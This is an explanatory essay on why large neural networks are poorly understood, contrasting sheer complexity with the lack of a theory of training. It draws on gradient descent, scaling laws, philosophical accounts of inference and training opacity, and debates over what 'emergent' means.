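# Why large AI models are poorly understood: complexity or a missing theory of training

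## What can be seen in a large model and what is not understood

A large AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. An automatic training procedure, rather than the developers, sets these numbers by making repeated small corrections using an enormous body of data. The finished model can translate, write software or answer questions about a text it has never processed. Anyone who has the model's files can read every number in them, but nobody can derive from the procedure and the data whether the model will work or which abilities it will have. Developers find that out by training the model and testing it.

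Researchers give two explanations for why large models are poorly understood. One is that the models are too big and complex for present methods of analysis. The other is that no adequate theory explains why training produces models that work on new data. Which explanation is right affects what to do next, because better methods of analysis would solve the first problem but might not help with the second.

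### What a neural network computes

Almost all large AI models are neural networks, which are mathematical functions built from layers of simple operations. A layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple nonlinear rule to the sums, such as replacing negative sums with zero. The next layer does the same with the results. In a language model, the numbers that enter the first layer represent words, and the last layer outputs probabilities for the next word.

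Mathematicians write the whole function as f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ (theta) is the list of all the model's weights, also called parameters. Training changes θ but not the architecture, which is the arrangement of the layers. Whether a language model produces fluent text or gibberish depends on θ, and researchers have no idea how to pick good values in advance, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025).

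So they start from random values and improve them, which requires a measure of how bad the current values are. That measure is the loss. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, write it as an average over n training examples:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an input, yᵢ is the correct answer, and ℓ is a penalty for the distance between the network's output and that answer. For a language model, xᵢ is a stretch of text and yᵢ is the word that follows it. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that word. A probability of one half gives a penalty of 0.69, and one in a hundred gives 4.6.

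Gradient descent is the rule that lowers the loss:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

The gradient, ∇L(θₜ), lists a slope for each parameter, which is how steeply the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little. The minus sign means each parameter moves in the opposite direction, and the learning rate, η (eta), sets the size of the step.

A toy network with two parameters, a and b, illustrates the arithmetic. Let its output be a·x₁ + b·x₂, its only training example be the input (1, 1) with the correct answer 3, and its loss be the squared error. At a = b = 0 the output is 0 and the loss is 9. The slope of the loss with respect to each parameter is −6, so one step with η = 0.1 moves both parameters to 0.6 and lowers the loss to 3.24. Further steps bring a and b closer to 1.5, where the loss is zero. Developers of large models apply the same rule, with refinements, to billions of parameters at once,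 and usually estimate the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step.

### Performance on new data

Training lowers the loss on the training examples, but users want a model that gives good answers to inputs that were not in the training data, an ability researchers call generalisation. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* explains the difficulty with dots on a chart. A straight line misses some of the dots, while a wiggly line through every dot fits the known data perfectly but goes wrong on new dots. Statisticians call this overfitting. Classical statistics implies that the risk of overfitting grows with the number of parameters, because more parameters make wiggly lines easier to find.

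Neural networks are often overparameterised, meaning they have enough parameters to fit their training data exactly in many different ways. The toy network is overparameterised because any a and b that add up to 3 fit its one example. The pairs (1.5, 1.5), (3, 0) and (−100, 103) all have zero loss, but on the new input (1, 0) they give the answers 1.5, 3 and −100. The training data don't determine which answer is right. Gradient descent ends at one of the pairs that fit, and which one depends on where it started. A theory of training would have to explain why training in real networks tends to end at parameters that give good answers on new inputs, when many others would fit the training data equally well and give bad answers.

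Language models are a less clear-cut case. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 32 billion parameters trained on about 5.5 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), far more text than 32 billion numbers could store word for word. The puzzle is how widely a model can apply what it has learned. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who was then also working at OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review that a model can learn to solve mathematics problems in English, then train on French literature, and then solve mathematics problems in French. He thinks statistics does little to explain this.

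In one respect large models are very predictable. Their loss on new data falls with scale along a smooth curve, and the formula for the curve is a scaling law. In its simplest form, for a model with N parameters,

L(N) = (N₀/N)^α

where N₀ and α are constants that researchers fit to measurements on smaller models. This is a power law, which appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. If α were 0.1, a model ten times larger would have a loss about 21% lower, and the next tenfold increase would take off another 21% of what was left. Formulas of the same shape describe the effect of more data and of more compute, the total amount of calculation spent on training. Within one family of architectures, as Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, report, these three quantities fix the final loss.

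No one knows why the curve is a power law, and no existing framework reliably predicts the exponent α from the data and the architecture. Simon and colleagues compare scaling laws to Kepler's and Boyle's laws, which scientists found by measurement and explained only later. Developers can still forecast the next model's loss by extrapolating the curve.

### What researchers can record

Those who train a model can observe the whole process. Simon and colleagues describe a deep learning system as an architecture, a dataset, a task that defines the loss, and an update rule with its starting values and settings. Experimenters can write all of these down and log every weight, slope and loss value at each step, along with the activations, which are the intermediate numbers inside the network as it processes an input. Quanta Magazine compares this to having a perfect map of a person's brain with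 an electrode on every neuron. Researchers can also change a parameter, or copy activations from one prompt into the processing of another, and see how the output changes.

Large models are poorly understood even when nothing about them is held back, so commercial secrecy cannot be the source of the problem. Many companies do keep the parameters and training data of their best models private, but Ettinger and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI, released every stage, data point and checkpoint (a saved copy of the parameters partway through training) of Olmo 3. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies a similar release for a model with 16 billion parameters. Outsiders can use such records to reproduce and audit the training, but explaining why it worked is a separate question.

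The number of parameters is also an obstacle. A person who read one parameter per second, day and night, would need about 2,200 years to read a model with 70 billion. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot put online in November 2026, has about 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Reading them all would take nearly 89,000 years. The model uses only 104 billion of them at a time, but even those would take about 3,300 years. The reader would still have learned very little, because the effect of each weight depends on all the others it combines with.

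Smaller, earlier networks were also hard to understand. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) discusses networks that recognise images or play the board game Go, some with only millions of weights. Fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and anyone who has taken a course on the subject can understand those lines. After training, the same people have a complete description of the network but still cannot say how it tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to the weights.

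### Two explanations

According to the complexity view, large models are poorly understood because they are too big and tangled for present methods of analysis. On this view, the limits are those of data science. Researchers lack methods that turn billions of measurements into a few statements a person can use, and they lack the compute to apply existing methods to every part of a model and every kind of input. Skilled people have too little time to examine the results. Repeat training runs are also scarce, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the data from those of the random starting values.

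Repeat runs are scarce and expensive. Ettinger and colleagues needed about 56 days on 1,024 graphics processors to produce the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, which is small compared with the largest models. They put the cost at $2.75 million. Ten such runs, identical except for the random starting values, would cost $27.5 million and occupy the same machines for about a year and a half.

The complexity view assumes that the data are available and that the numbers have a shorter description which analysis could find. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) defends a modest version of the second assumption: there is no guarantee of a satisfying description for every trained network, but it is reasonable to expect a description more compressed than a list of all the weights and activations. This claim is plausible but weak, because a description a thousand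 times shorter than 2.8 trillion numbers could still fill a library.

*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) further supports the complexity view. It attributes the central difficulty to the features that networks learn, which are internal patterns that stand for something but that people cannot readily interpret. It also points out that deep learning has more theory than its reputation suggests. Mathematicians have proved that large enough networks can approximate a very wide range of functions, that gradient-based training converges in simple settings, and that more data narrows the possible gap between performance on training examples and on new ones. These results do not explain large models, because the bounds are loose and proving that good parameters exist does not show that gradient descent will reach them.

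The theory-gap view is that large models are poorly understood because no adequate theory explains why training yields working models. With such a theory, a researcher who knew the architecture, the data and the update rule could work out from principles, before training, roughly how well the model would perform and what it would be able to do. The theory need not consist of theorems. *Can we develop theoretical explanations for today's AI systems?* (2023), by the AI company Imbue, summarises an essay in which Mikhail Belkin, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, uses "theory" to mean identifying measurable quantities and describing their patterns mathematically, as in physics and engineering.

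The code for training a large model fits on a few screens, and people understand the rule for a single step, but knowing that rule is not enough to predict where a million steps lead. In an interview with Imbue, Daniel Kunin, a lead author of the 2026 paper on a theory of deep learning, compared the situation with civil engineering. A bridge engineer designs the bridge itself and can work out how each choice affects whether it falls, whereas a neural network engineer designs a process that produces the network.

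The two views disagree about whether researchers would understand a large model if they had a complete catalogue of its parts, what each part does, and how the parts combine to produce each answer. On the complexity view they would, and better tools alone, given enough compute and people, would get them there. On the theory-gap view they would still not know why the model succeeds. They could not explain why gradient descent built those parts rather than something that fits the training data and fails elsewhere, or predict which parts to expect after a change in the data. Simon and colleagues draw a parallel with evolution, which explains how the organs that anatomists describe came to exist.

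The two views also lead to different predictions for the coming years. If complexity is the whole explanation, researchers should get better at forecasting what a new training run will produce as they get better at dissecting finished models. If a theory of training is missing, those forecasts could stay poor even if dissection advances a long way.

Simon and colleagues point to both complexity and a missing theory, and see the first as the reason for the second. Their paper opens by admitting that "we have no unified scientific framework that explains why or how" neural networks perform as they do. They write that the central challenge is "not *opacity*, but *complexity*", where opacity means that something is hidden. The parts of a training system interact in nonlinear ways and in a huge number of dimensions, and the data have resisted any simple characterisation. Simon and colleagues expect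 researchers to overcome this complexity with a mathematical theory of training, modelled on physics, that they call learning mechanics.

Belkin had been blunter in March 2024, when he told MIT Technology Review, "Our theoretical analysis is so far off what these models can do." He recalled that his group's theory had seemed to explain the basics until models arrived that could speak 100 languages. Theorists have made progress in the nearly three years since, but Huang and Deng still begin their review of November 2026 by saying that practical success has far outpaced theoretical understanding.

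Both views can be true, because explaining how a trained model gets from an input to an output may not explain how the training data led to its parameters, or vice versa. *Quick paper review*, a critique of the case for learning mechanics, objects that such a theory offers no hope of revealing the algorithms that any particular network has learned. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, a follow-up by the same author, softens the overall verdict and finds parts of the work on infinitely wide and deep networks more interesting than expected. However, the objection about particular networks does not depend on how interesting the theory is. For example, a formula could accurately predict the loss of every future model without explaining how any one of them adds two numbers.

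Lillicrap and Kording suspect that a network trained on a complex task may have no compact description, in which case better tools would not find one, even if theory advances. Much of what such a network stores is detail about the world. Their example is balloons, which are made of rubber or foil, are often held by children or clowns, and are red in a famous song. Facts like these do not follow from a few rules. If Lillicrap and Kording are right, only the training could be described briefly, and the trained model would remain about as complicated as the world that supplied its data. They do not claim to have shown this, and suggest that researchers might look for a proof.

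## Two kinds of opacity: the trained model and its training

Lillicrap and Kording suspect that the training of a large model can be described briefly but the trained model cannot. If they are right, people could understand how a model came about without understanding the model itself. Philosophers of science call such failures of understanding "opacity". They use the word more broadly than Simon and colleagues, who use it to mean that something is hidden. In the philosophers' sense, a process can be opaque even when every step is recorded.

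*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) gives the usual starting definition. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at that time, roughly the steps that matter for justifying or explaining the result. Which steps are relevant can depend on the person, since one reader of a proof may need a step that another finds trivial. The process is essentially opaque if human limits make it impossible for the person ever to know all these elements. Humphreys had in mind computer simulations, which perform too many calculations too quickly for anyone to follow.

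Large neural networks are opaque in the same way. Anyone with the files can check a single multiplication, but nobody can check them all. Humphreys also quotes a remark by the physicist Steven Weinberg that illustrates a different difficulty, which is having all the steps but lacking the concepts to make sense of them. A computer that tracked every molecule in a glass of water would produce "a mountain of computer tape", and it is hard to see how anyone would recognise turbulence or temperature in it.

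A large model could be opaque in its inference, the calculation that leads from a particular input to an output, or in its training. Anders Søgaard, a professor at the University of Copenhagen, defines both kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque when experts cannot, on inspection, say why in general it gives output y for input x. It is training-opaque when they cannot, on inspection, say how in general its parameters resulted from its training data. He compares the two with the reasons a doctor might give for a diagnosis of cancer. Pointing to a patch on the X-ray that looks like a tumour corresponds to explaining inference, and saying that earlier patients with the same symptoms had cancer corresponds to explaining training.

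The philosopher Florian Boge similarly distinguishes how-opacity from what-opacity. How-opacity concerns the way training changes the network's function in response to data. What-opacity concerns what the network has learned, meaning the features of the data that its predictions depend on. One of his examples comes from particle physics, where researchers fed deep networks simple detector measurements, such as the momentum of each track. The networks did almost as well as when they also received quantities that physicists calculate from those measurements, such as the mass of a particle that had already decayed. Other methods depended much more on the calculated quantities. The physicists concluded that the networks had learned the same information from the simple measurements. They could check this because the data were simulated and they knew which quantities to look for, but they might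 not know that in a search for unknown particles.

Boge argues that the two kinds of opacity are independent because researchers can study either while ignoring the other. One team measured how much information each layer carried about the input and the output during training, using dot patterns whose meaning was irrelevant. Another removed information about one physical quantity at a time from the data and recorded how much worse the network did, without looking at how it had learned.

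Søgaard and Boge both separate a model's training from the trained model. Boge's how-opacity and Søgaard's training-opacity largely overlap, although Søgaard's definition concerns where the parameters come from and Boge's concerns how the function changes. What-opacity and inference-opacity differ more. A physicist might know that a network relies on a particle's mass, which would reduce its what-opacity, and still be unable to say how the layers calculate the mass or why one collision counted as a discovery. Boge also believes that what-opacity is unique to deep learning, whereas people commonly attribute inference-opacity to other machine learning methods too. Søgaard notes that if Boge is right, the two notions must differ.

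### Adding one property to a simple model

Søgaard proposes testing what makes neural networks opaque by adding one of their properties to a transparent model and considering whether the result is opaque. Removing a property from a network would be less informative, because the network could stay opaque for other reasons even if that property contributed to its opacity.

One of his transparent models is a small decision tree, a flowchart of questions that anyone can follow. A tree can ask whether an object is red or blue, then whether it is a cylinder or a box, and output 1 for red cylinders and blue boxes and 0 for the rest. The other is a small Naive Bayes classifier, which combines simple frequencies and is called naive because it treats the words in a message as independent. Suppose "prize" occurs in 40% of spam messages and 1% of ordinary ones, and "meeting" in 5% of spam and 20% of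 ordinary messages. If spam and ordinary mail are equally common, "prize" makes the odds 40 to 1 in favour of spam and "meeting" divides them by four, so a message with both words has odds of 10 to 1. A person can work out all the classifier's parameters by counting messages, in any order.

Size is the first property to add. A person can explain a model's verdict on a short film review by saying that four positive words outweigh two negative ones. In a very long review, thousands of words may contribute, often with no small group that decides the verdict, and nobody can keep them all in mind. A Naive Bayes model with a billion parameters is therefore inference-opaque. It isn't training-opaque, because anyone can still recompute each parameter as a frequency in the data.

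Continuity, the use of values on a continuous scale, does not by itself make a model hard to understand. Naive Bayes already uses such values, and a small tree that asks whether someone is taller than a certain height is easy to follow. Nonlinearity does not explain the difficulty either. The tree for coloured shapes is nonlinear, and the most common nonlinear rule in networks works like a simple income tax with a different rate above a threshold.

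Instrumentality means that a model's parameters have no meaning assigned in advance. Some philosophers attribute opacity to this, since no number in a middle layer is defined to correspond to anything in the world. Søgaard replies that scientists routinely combine variables. Mass, for example, is the product of volume and density, and a small decision tree that splits on mass is no harder to understand than one that splits on volume.

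The last property is incrementality, meaning the model learns from small batches of data in sequence. The order of the data can therefore affect the result, as a model with a single parameter, w, shows. Its output is w, which starts at 0, and its two training examples have the correct answers 4 and 8. With squared error and a learning rate of 0.25, each step moves w halfway to the current answer. If 4 comes first, w goes to 2 and then to 5, but if 8 comes first, w goes to 4 and stays there. A method that stored the average would give 6 in either order. Someone who finds the number 4 in the trained model's file cannot tell how it got there without knowing the order. In a real network, millions of examples may have affected each parameter.

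However, incrementality does not cause inference-opacity. A network's random starting values could, by an extraordinary coincidence, be identical to the parameters another network reached through training. The two networks would be equally hard to interpret, even though only one had been trained.

| Property added to a transparent model | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
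|---|---|---|
| Size (very many parameters) | Yes | No |
| Continuity (values on a continuous scale) | No | No |
| Nonlinearity (effects that do not simply add up) | No | No |
| Instrumentality (parameters without assigned meanings) | No | No |
| Incrementality (learning from batches in sequence) | No | Yes, unless the result is the same in every order |

The last row includes an exception because at least one method for building decision trees learns step by step but always arrives at the same tree.

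Søgaard argues against the idea that the combination of all five properties makes networks opaque, since some networks have binary parameters or no nonlinear rule. He also knows of no small model that is inference-opaque, however it was trained, though he does not claim to have proved that size is the only cause. He judged what an expert could follow without testing this on experts. His judgements are convincing for the small examples, but it is less clear that the number of parameters is the right measure of size.

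### Large models with short descriptions

Size alone does not make a model opaque. It matters when nobody has a short description of what the model does. For example, a table of the sums of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 9,999 has 100 million entries, so a model that consists of this table is inference-opaque by Søgaard's reasoning. But an expert who looks at a few dozen entries will notice that they are sums, and can then explain the output for any input.

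Søgaard could reply that the table is opaque until somebody notices the pattern. That would make opacity depend on what people know, as it does in Humphreys's definition. Humphreys similarly argues that if mathematicians found exact formulas for equations that computer simulations now solve step by step, the relation between a model and its application would no longer be opaque.

Søgaard himself treats inference-opacity as a problem of summarising. The aim is to find a smaller model g that behaves much like the network f, which amounts to minimising

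D(f, g) + λ·S(g)

where D is the discrepancy between the two, S is the size of the summary, and λ (lambda) sets how much accuracy to give up for brevity. A half-page summary of a long novel leaves out more than a full page does. Researchers can often delete 19 out of 20 parameters with little loss of performance, but for a network with a million parameters that leaves 50,000, still far too many to take in. Whether a much shorter g exists for a large language model is something the number of parameters cannot settle.

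The number of parameters can also understate a system's size. The rule that replaces x with 3.9x(1 − x) has one parameter, but if it is applied 1,000 times, nobody can say why a starting value of 0.3 ends up above or below one half without doing the calculation. Søgaard would probably count the 1,000 steps as size, since he does so for long chains of nonlinear operations. On that reading, his result is that inference-opacity comes from having more computation than a person can follow and no known shortcut, which is close to the complexity view.

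### A list of circuits and a theorem about loss

Two thought experiments help to separate the questions. In the first, researchers have the complete catalogue of parts that the two views disagree about, but no account of training. The catalogue lists all of a model's circuits, which are sets of connected internal features that each carry out a computation. It would also have to cover how the circuits work together, because Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that a divide-and-conquer strategy does not reveal how a trained system works as a whole. If the catalogue were short enough to use, the model would no longer be inference-opaque. If it had ten million entries, the researchers would need a summary and would face Søgaard's trade-off again.

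Suppose researchers find that one circuit in a model adds numbers by carrying digits. They can then explain why the model generalises to sums that were not in its training data, because the procedure works for any numbers. But they don't know why gradient descent produced this procedure rather than a table of the training sums, which would have fitted the data just as well. They would have to train more models to find out whether different random starting values would produce the same circuit, or how much arithmetic they could remove from the data before the circuit failed to form.

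In the second case, mathematicians have proved a theorem that gives the loss on new text at every point in training from the architecture, the data and the update rule, but they cannot identify a single circuit. Developers would know in advance how well a model would perform on average and how changes to the data would affect its performance. If the proof also showed why the loss falls, it would solve much of the generalisation puzzle.

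But two models with the same average loss can differ by subject. One could have a loss of 1 on arithmetic and 3 on French, and another the reverse. On a test with equal amounts of each, both would have a loss of 2, and the theorem would not distinguish them. A stronger theorem might give the loss for each subject, or even for each prompt. Applying a theorem that detailed could take as much work as training and running the model. Users could then predict the model's loss on a prompt, but if it gave a patient dangerous advice, nobody could explain which internal steps had led to it.

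So researchers could come to understand how trained models work without answering the central question about training, and the reverse is also possible. In practice, progress on one would probably help with the other. A list of circuits from many models would give theorists something to explain, and researchers could use a theory of training to decide which circuits to look for.

### Using an opaque model to understand the world

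Scientists often use a neural network to understand something else, such as a disease or the weather, and they may be able to do so even if nobody understands the network. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that the network's complexity is less of an obstacle to this than it seems. In her view, understanding is limited by link uncertainty, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the thing it is about.

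Her argument begins with a much simpler model. The economist Thomas Schelling placed two kinds of coins on a board and moved any coin when fewer than 30% of its neighbours were its own kind. The board ended up segregated, although no coin needed a majority of its own kind nearby. We can learn from this that mild preferences could produce segregation, even if we don't know which programming language a later version used or the path each coin took. To learn whether they do produce it in real cities, researchers needed evidence about why people move, not more knowledge of the program.

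Sullivan then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque. Deep Patient used hospital records to predict 78 medical conditions and was 15% more accurate than competing methods. One of its developers said, "we can build these models, but we don't know how they work". Another network identifies skin cancer from photographs. A third predicts people's sexual orientation from their faces, and its developers took it as support for a theory about hormones before birth. Sullivan argues that the skin cancer network offers the most understanding because doctors already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer. Deep Patient offers less because it partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests. The face network offers the least because it relies partly on grooming and on how people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with hormones.

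The comparison is good evidence that the link to the world matters. But opacity was the same in all three cases, so the comparison cannot show that opacity has no effect. The philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart make much the same point in their reply to Sullivan.

Räz and Beisbart also reject Sullivan's analogy with ordinary software. Sullivan points out that a climate scientist can use a program that calculates factorials (such as 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) without knowing which of two standard methods it uses. They answer that the scientist knows what a factorial is. No one has a comparable definition of the function that a network computes when it recognises handwritten digits. Even if each image has only 28 by 28 pixels, each either black or white, there are about 10²³⁶ possible images, and the only complete description of what the network does with them is the network itself. Sullivan also relies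 on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output. Each map describes the network's behaviour only near one image, and some of the methods that produce these maps fail basic checks of whether the map depends on what the network has learned.

Räz and Beisbart's main objection concerns the meaning of understanding. They accept that a network adds to what people understand in a weak sense when it makes accurate predictions, suggests possible causes and points to promising experiments. But an explanation has to give the actual reasons for something. If nobody knows why a network predicts well, it may be relying on a coincidence in the data, in which case its success reveals nothing about causes. They trace this problem to the gap in theory. They argue that a proof that a network performs well even in the worst case could make scientists more confident that it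 was not relying on such coincidences.

This last step is weaker than the rest. Sullivan mentions a classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. If every wolf in a collection of photographs stands in snow, and no dog does, a snow detector will perform perfectly on further photographs from the same collection. A proof that it generalises to them would be correct but would not expose the mistake. A stronger theorem would have to cover photographs from elsewhere, which requires assumptions about how they differ. Looking inside the network could reveal the problem directly. Räz and Beisbart are right that explanation requires a better understanding of networks, but in this case we need to understand the trained network at least as much as its training.

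Beisbart takes up this side of the problem in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025), where he asks what a scientist would need to understand why something is the case after a network has predicted it. There must be a correct explanation, and the scientist must accept it for good reasons and be able to use it to work out what would happen in slightly different circumstances. A typical network fails the first condition, because no one knows whether it contains an explanation. His example is a group of 32 networks that forecast the weather almost as well as a leading conventional model, although their makers used almost no knowledge of the weather to build them. A forecast can be written as an argument with two premises. The first gives the current weather, and the second is that later weather depends on it in the way the network's function f specifies. The second premise may be true,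 but it isn't a known law and doesn't describe a cause.

A conventional weather simulation is also far too complex for anyone to follow, but its programmers put the laws of fluid motion into it. Beisbart concludes that the crucial problem with a network is that scientists lack informative higher-level descriptions of what it does with information about the world, not that it is opaque in Humphreys's sense. Link uncertainty isn't the crucial problem either, because there could be excellent evidence that a network tracks the weather accurately without anyone knowing whether it contains an explanation. Weinberg saw the same lack of higher-level descriptions in the mountain of tape. In a later chapter, *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?*, Beisbart (2026) weighs the two more evenly, treating both opacity of Humphreys's kind and the lack of higher-level descriptions as partial causes of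 people's difficulties with machine learning.

### Which opacity each view is about

The complexity view is mainly about inference-opacity. Its supporters want to explain a trained model's outputs and expect better analysis to supply the descriptions that Beisbart finds missing. Søgaard's test supports them up to a point, because people cannot follow large amounts of computation when no shortcut is known. It remains an open question whether such descriptions exist for large models.

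The theory-gap view is about training, but Søgaard's definition of training-opacity does not quite capture it. The one-parameter model becomes training-opaque as soon as the order of its two examples is lost. The theory of its training is still complete, since every step moves w halfway to the current answer. Olmo 3 is the opposite case, because the record of its training is public but the theory is missing.

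Räz (2024) argues in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* that an account of an output that included the whole model, all its training data and the entire training process would not explain the output, because no one could grasp it. Tracing one parameter back through millions of updates is therefore also partly a problem of scale, and the complexity view can account for that part of training-opacity.

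A more general question remains for the theory-gap view. Räz classifies explanations by what they explain and what they draw on. Some explain a single output by means of the trained model, which is what most interpretability methods attempt. Others explain the function that a model computes by means of the model and the procedure that trained it. He distinguishes both from theoretical explanations, which apply to a whole class of models and need not refer to any particular output. The question of why deep networks generalise well on images, text and many other kinds of data calls for a theoretical explanation, and a person could know the history of every parameter in one network without being able to answer it.

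## What "emergent" means and whether it rules out a short theory

A theory of why deep networks generalise well might be too long for people to grasp, and some researchers suspect it would be. If they are right, the complexity view and the theory-gap view are both too optimistic, because there is no short explanation for better tools or better mathematics to uncover.

Discussions of this possibility often depend on the meaning of "emergent", a word researchers apply to many abilities of large models. The word has several meanings. In one, an emergent ability is one that no theory could predict without running the training. In another, a system is emergent only if it has a short theory. Three examples help distinguish the meanings: the pressure of a gas, a small moving pattern in a simulated world called the Game of Life, and a language model's ability to add three-digit numbers.

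### Three examples

Pressure is the force per unit of area that molecules exert on the walls of a container as they bounce off. Take a molecule of mass m in a cubic box with sides of length L, moving towards one wall at speed v. Each bounce reverses its motion and gives the wall a momentum of 2mv. The molecule returns after a time 2L/v, so its average force on the wall is mv²/L. Adding up N molecules and dividing by the wall's area, L², gives

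P = N m ⟨v²⟩ / V

where V is the volume of the box and ⟨v²⟩ is the average of v² over all the molecules. Nobody could follow the molecules one by one. As *Prediction* (2010) points out, each molecule in an office takes a chaotic path that becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. But the formula needs only an average, and random deviations from an average shrink roughly as 1/√N. A cubic metre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²⁵ molecules, so the deviations are around one part in five trillion.

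The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life takes place on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive one step earlier. A live cell dies unless two or three of its neighbours were alive. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that changes shape at each step and returns to its original shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal.

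*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives figures for three-digit addition. A language model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the answers right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

### Five ways to use the word

In *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws but denied that people who know those laws can start from them and reconstruct the world. His main evidence was broken symmetry, in which a large system lacks a symmetry that the laws have. The nitrogen atom in an ammonia molecule flips from one side of the three hydrogen atoms to the other about 30 billion times a second, so in the long run the molecule favours neither side, as the laws require. A similar but heavier molecule flips a tenth as often. Sugar molecules, with about 40 atoms, never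 flip, and those that living things make all twist the same way. The same laws govern all these molecules, but chemists need a new concept, handedness, to describe sugar.

The pressure of a gas is a poor example of what Anderson meant. He set gases aside because they don't break symmetry in this way, and the derivation above gets from molecules to pressure in a few lines. A model learning to add is a better example, because people know the update rule completely but cannot work out from it that the model will learn to add. But Anderson did not think such gaps are permanent. Physicists had all the fundamental laws they needed to explain superconductivity 30 years before they explained it. Deep learning theory could be at a similar stage, so its failures so far are weak evidence that no theory exists.

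The philosopher Mark Bedau gave a more exact definition in *Weak Emergence* (1997). He calls a large-scale state of a system weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rule for the parts and the external conditions, such as the starting state, but only by simulation. Simulating means applying the rule step by step, so the work grows with the length of the forecast. The path of a lone glider is not weakly emergent, because working out four steps is enough to predict that it will be a million cells further along after four million. The R pentomino, which also has five live cells, throws out debris and gliders until it settles down after 1,103 steps in a region of 51 by 109 cells. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find this out is to run it.

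Addition in a language model seems to be weakly emergent too. The rule is gradient descent, the external conditions are the data and the random starting values, and the only known way to find out whether the model will add is to train it. But Bedau's definition requires that no shortcut exists, even an undiscovered one, and he had no proof of that even for the R pentomino. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports an objection from critics such as Wilson that Bedau's concept can only be about what people know. Calling addition weakly emergent is no argument against a theory of training on either view, because it assumes that no theory could predict addition without simulation if Bedau is right, and means only that nobody can do so yet if Wilson is.

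Strong emergence is a much more radical idea. The philosopher David Chalmers calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the parts (*Varieties of Emergence*, 2002). He also distinguishes strong from weak emergence in *Strong and weak emergence* (2006). He thinks consciousness is the only clear case of the strong kind. None of the three examples qualifies. A model's answer to a sum, for instance, can be deduced from its parameters and the prompt by arithmetic. However, Chalmers uses "weakly emergent" for anything unexpected given the low-level principles, so he counts gliders as a clear case of weak emergence.

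Machine learning researchers usually call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, following *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). Wei and colleagues conclude that nobody could have predicted such an ability simply by extrapolating from the smaller models. Gas pressure is not emergent in this sense, because at a fixed temperature and volume, doubling the number of molecules doubles the pressure. The ability to add numbers is emergent if the jump in accuracy between smaller and larger models is real and not a product of how researchers score the answers. But extrapolation is only one method of prediction. Nobody could tell from measurements of water's volume between 20 and 90 °C that it will boil at 100 °C, yet physicists have a good theory of boiling. Wei and colleagues also note that better data may lower the scale at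 which an ability appears.

Other researchers call an ability emergent if nobody explicitly trained the model for it. Krakauer and colleagues list studies that use the word this way for analogical reasoning, legal reasoning and a grasp of numbers. Whether addition qualifies depends on what counts as training for it. The developers may never have set addition as a task, but their training text contains sums, and a model that is good at predicting what follows "347 + 288 =" has to produce 635. This sense of "emergent" concerns what the developers intended, so an ability can qualify whether or not a theory could predict it.

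### Emergence as a shorter description

Krakauer and colleagues think that machine learning researchers have lost the idea that makes emergence useful in science. They require at least a coarse-graining, which replaces many microscopic variables with a few larger-scale ones, and the resulting shorter description must still predict what the system does. Fluid dynamics, for instance, describes a liquid by bulk properties such as pressure and ignores the position of each molecule. The change need not be sudden. They say that the term typically applies when at least some of five conditions hold:

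- Scaling: adding more parts of the same general kind produces a new organisation that has a short description.
- Criticality: the system changes rapidly or abruptly, as water does when it freezes, and its new organisation calls for a new description.
- Compression: the system works better because it uses compressed internal representations.
- Novel bases: the system finds a small set of building blocks, a kind of internal alphabet, with which it encodes regularities.
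- Generalisation: what the system learned on one task also works on different ones. This is a stricter test than good performance on new data of the same kind.

Pressure easily passes this test. A glider plausibly does too, because its position and direction predict its path, at least until it hits something. To show that addition passes, someone would have to find variables inside the network, perhaps ones that stand for digits and carries, and use them to predict the model's answers without reference to the individual weights. The jump in accuracy from 8% to 80% doesn't show this. If the model relied on thousands of unrelated tricks instead, its addition would not be emergent however accurate it was. Krakauer and colleagues similarly point out that an ordinary program that works only once its last component is in place improves abruptly, but nobody would call that emergence.

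One of their candidates for compression is a network trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. It formed an internal representation of the board, although a later study described this as a large "bag of heuristics". They find unpublished work by Guth and Ménard more persuasive than most claims based on scaling. In that work, as network size increased, loss on new data rose to a peak and then fell, and the statistics of the weights changed from one mathematical form to another at the same point.

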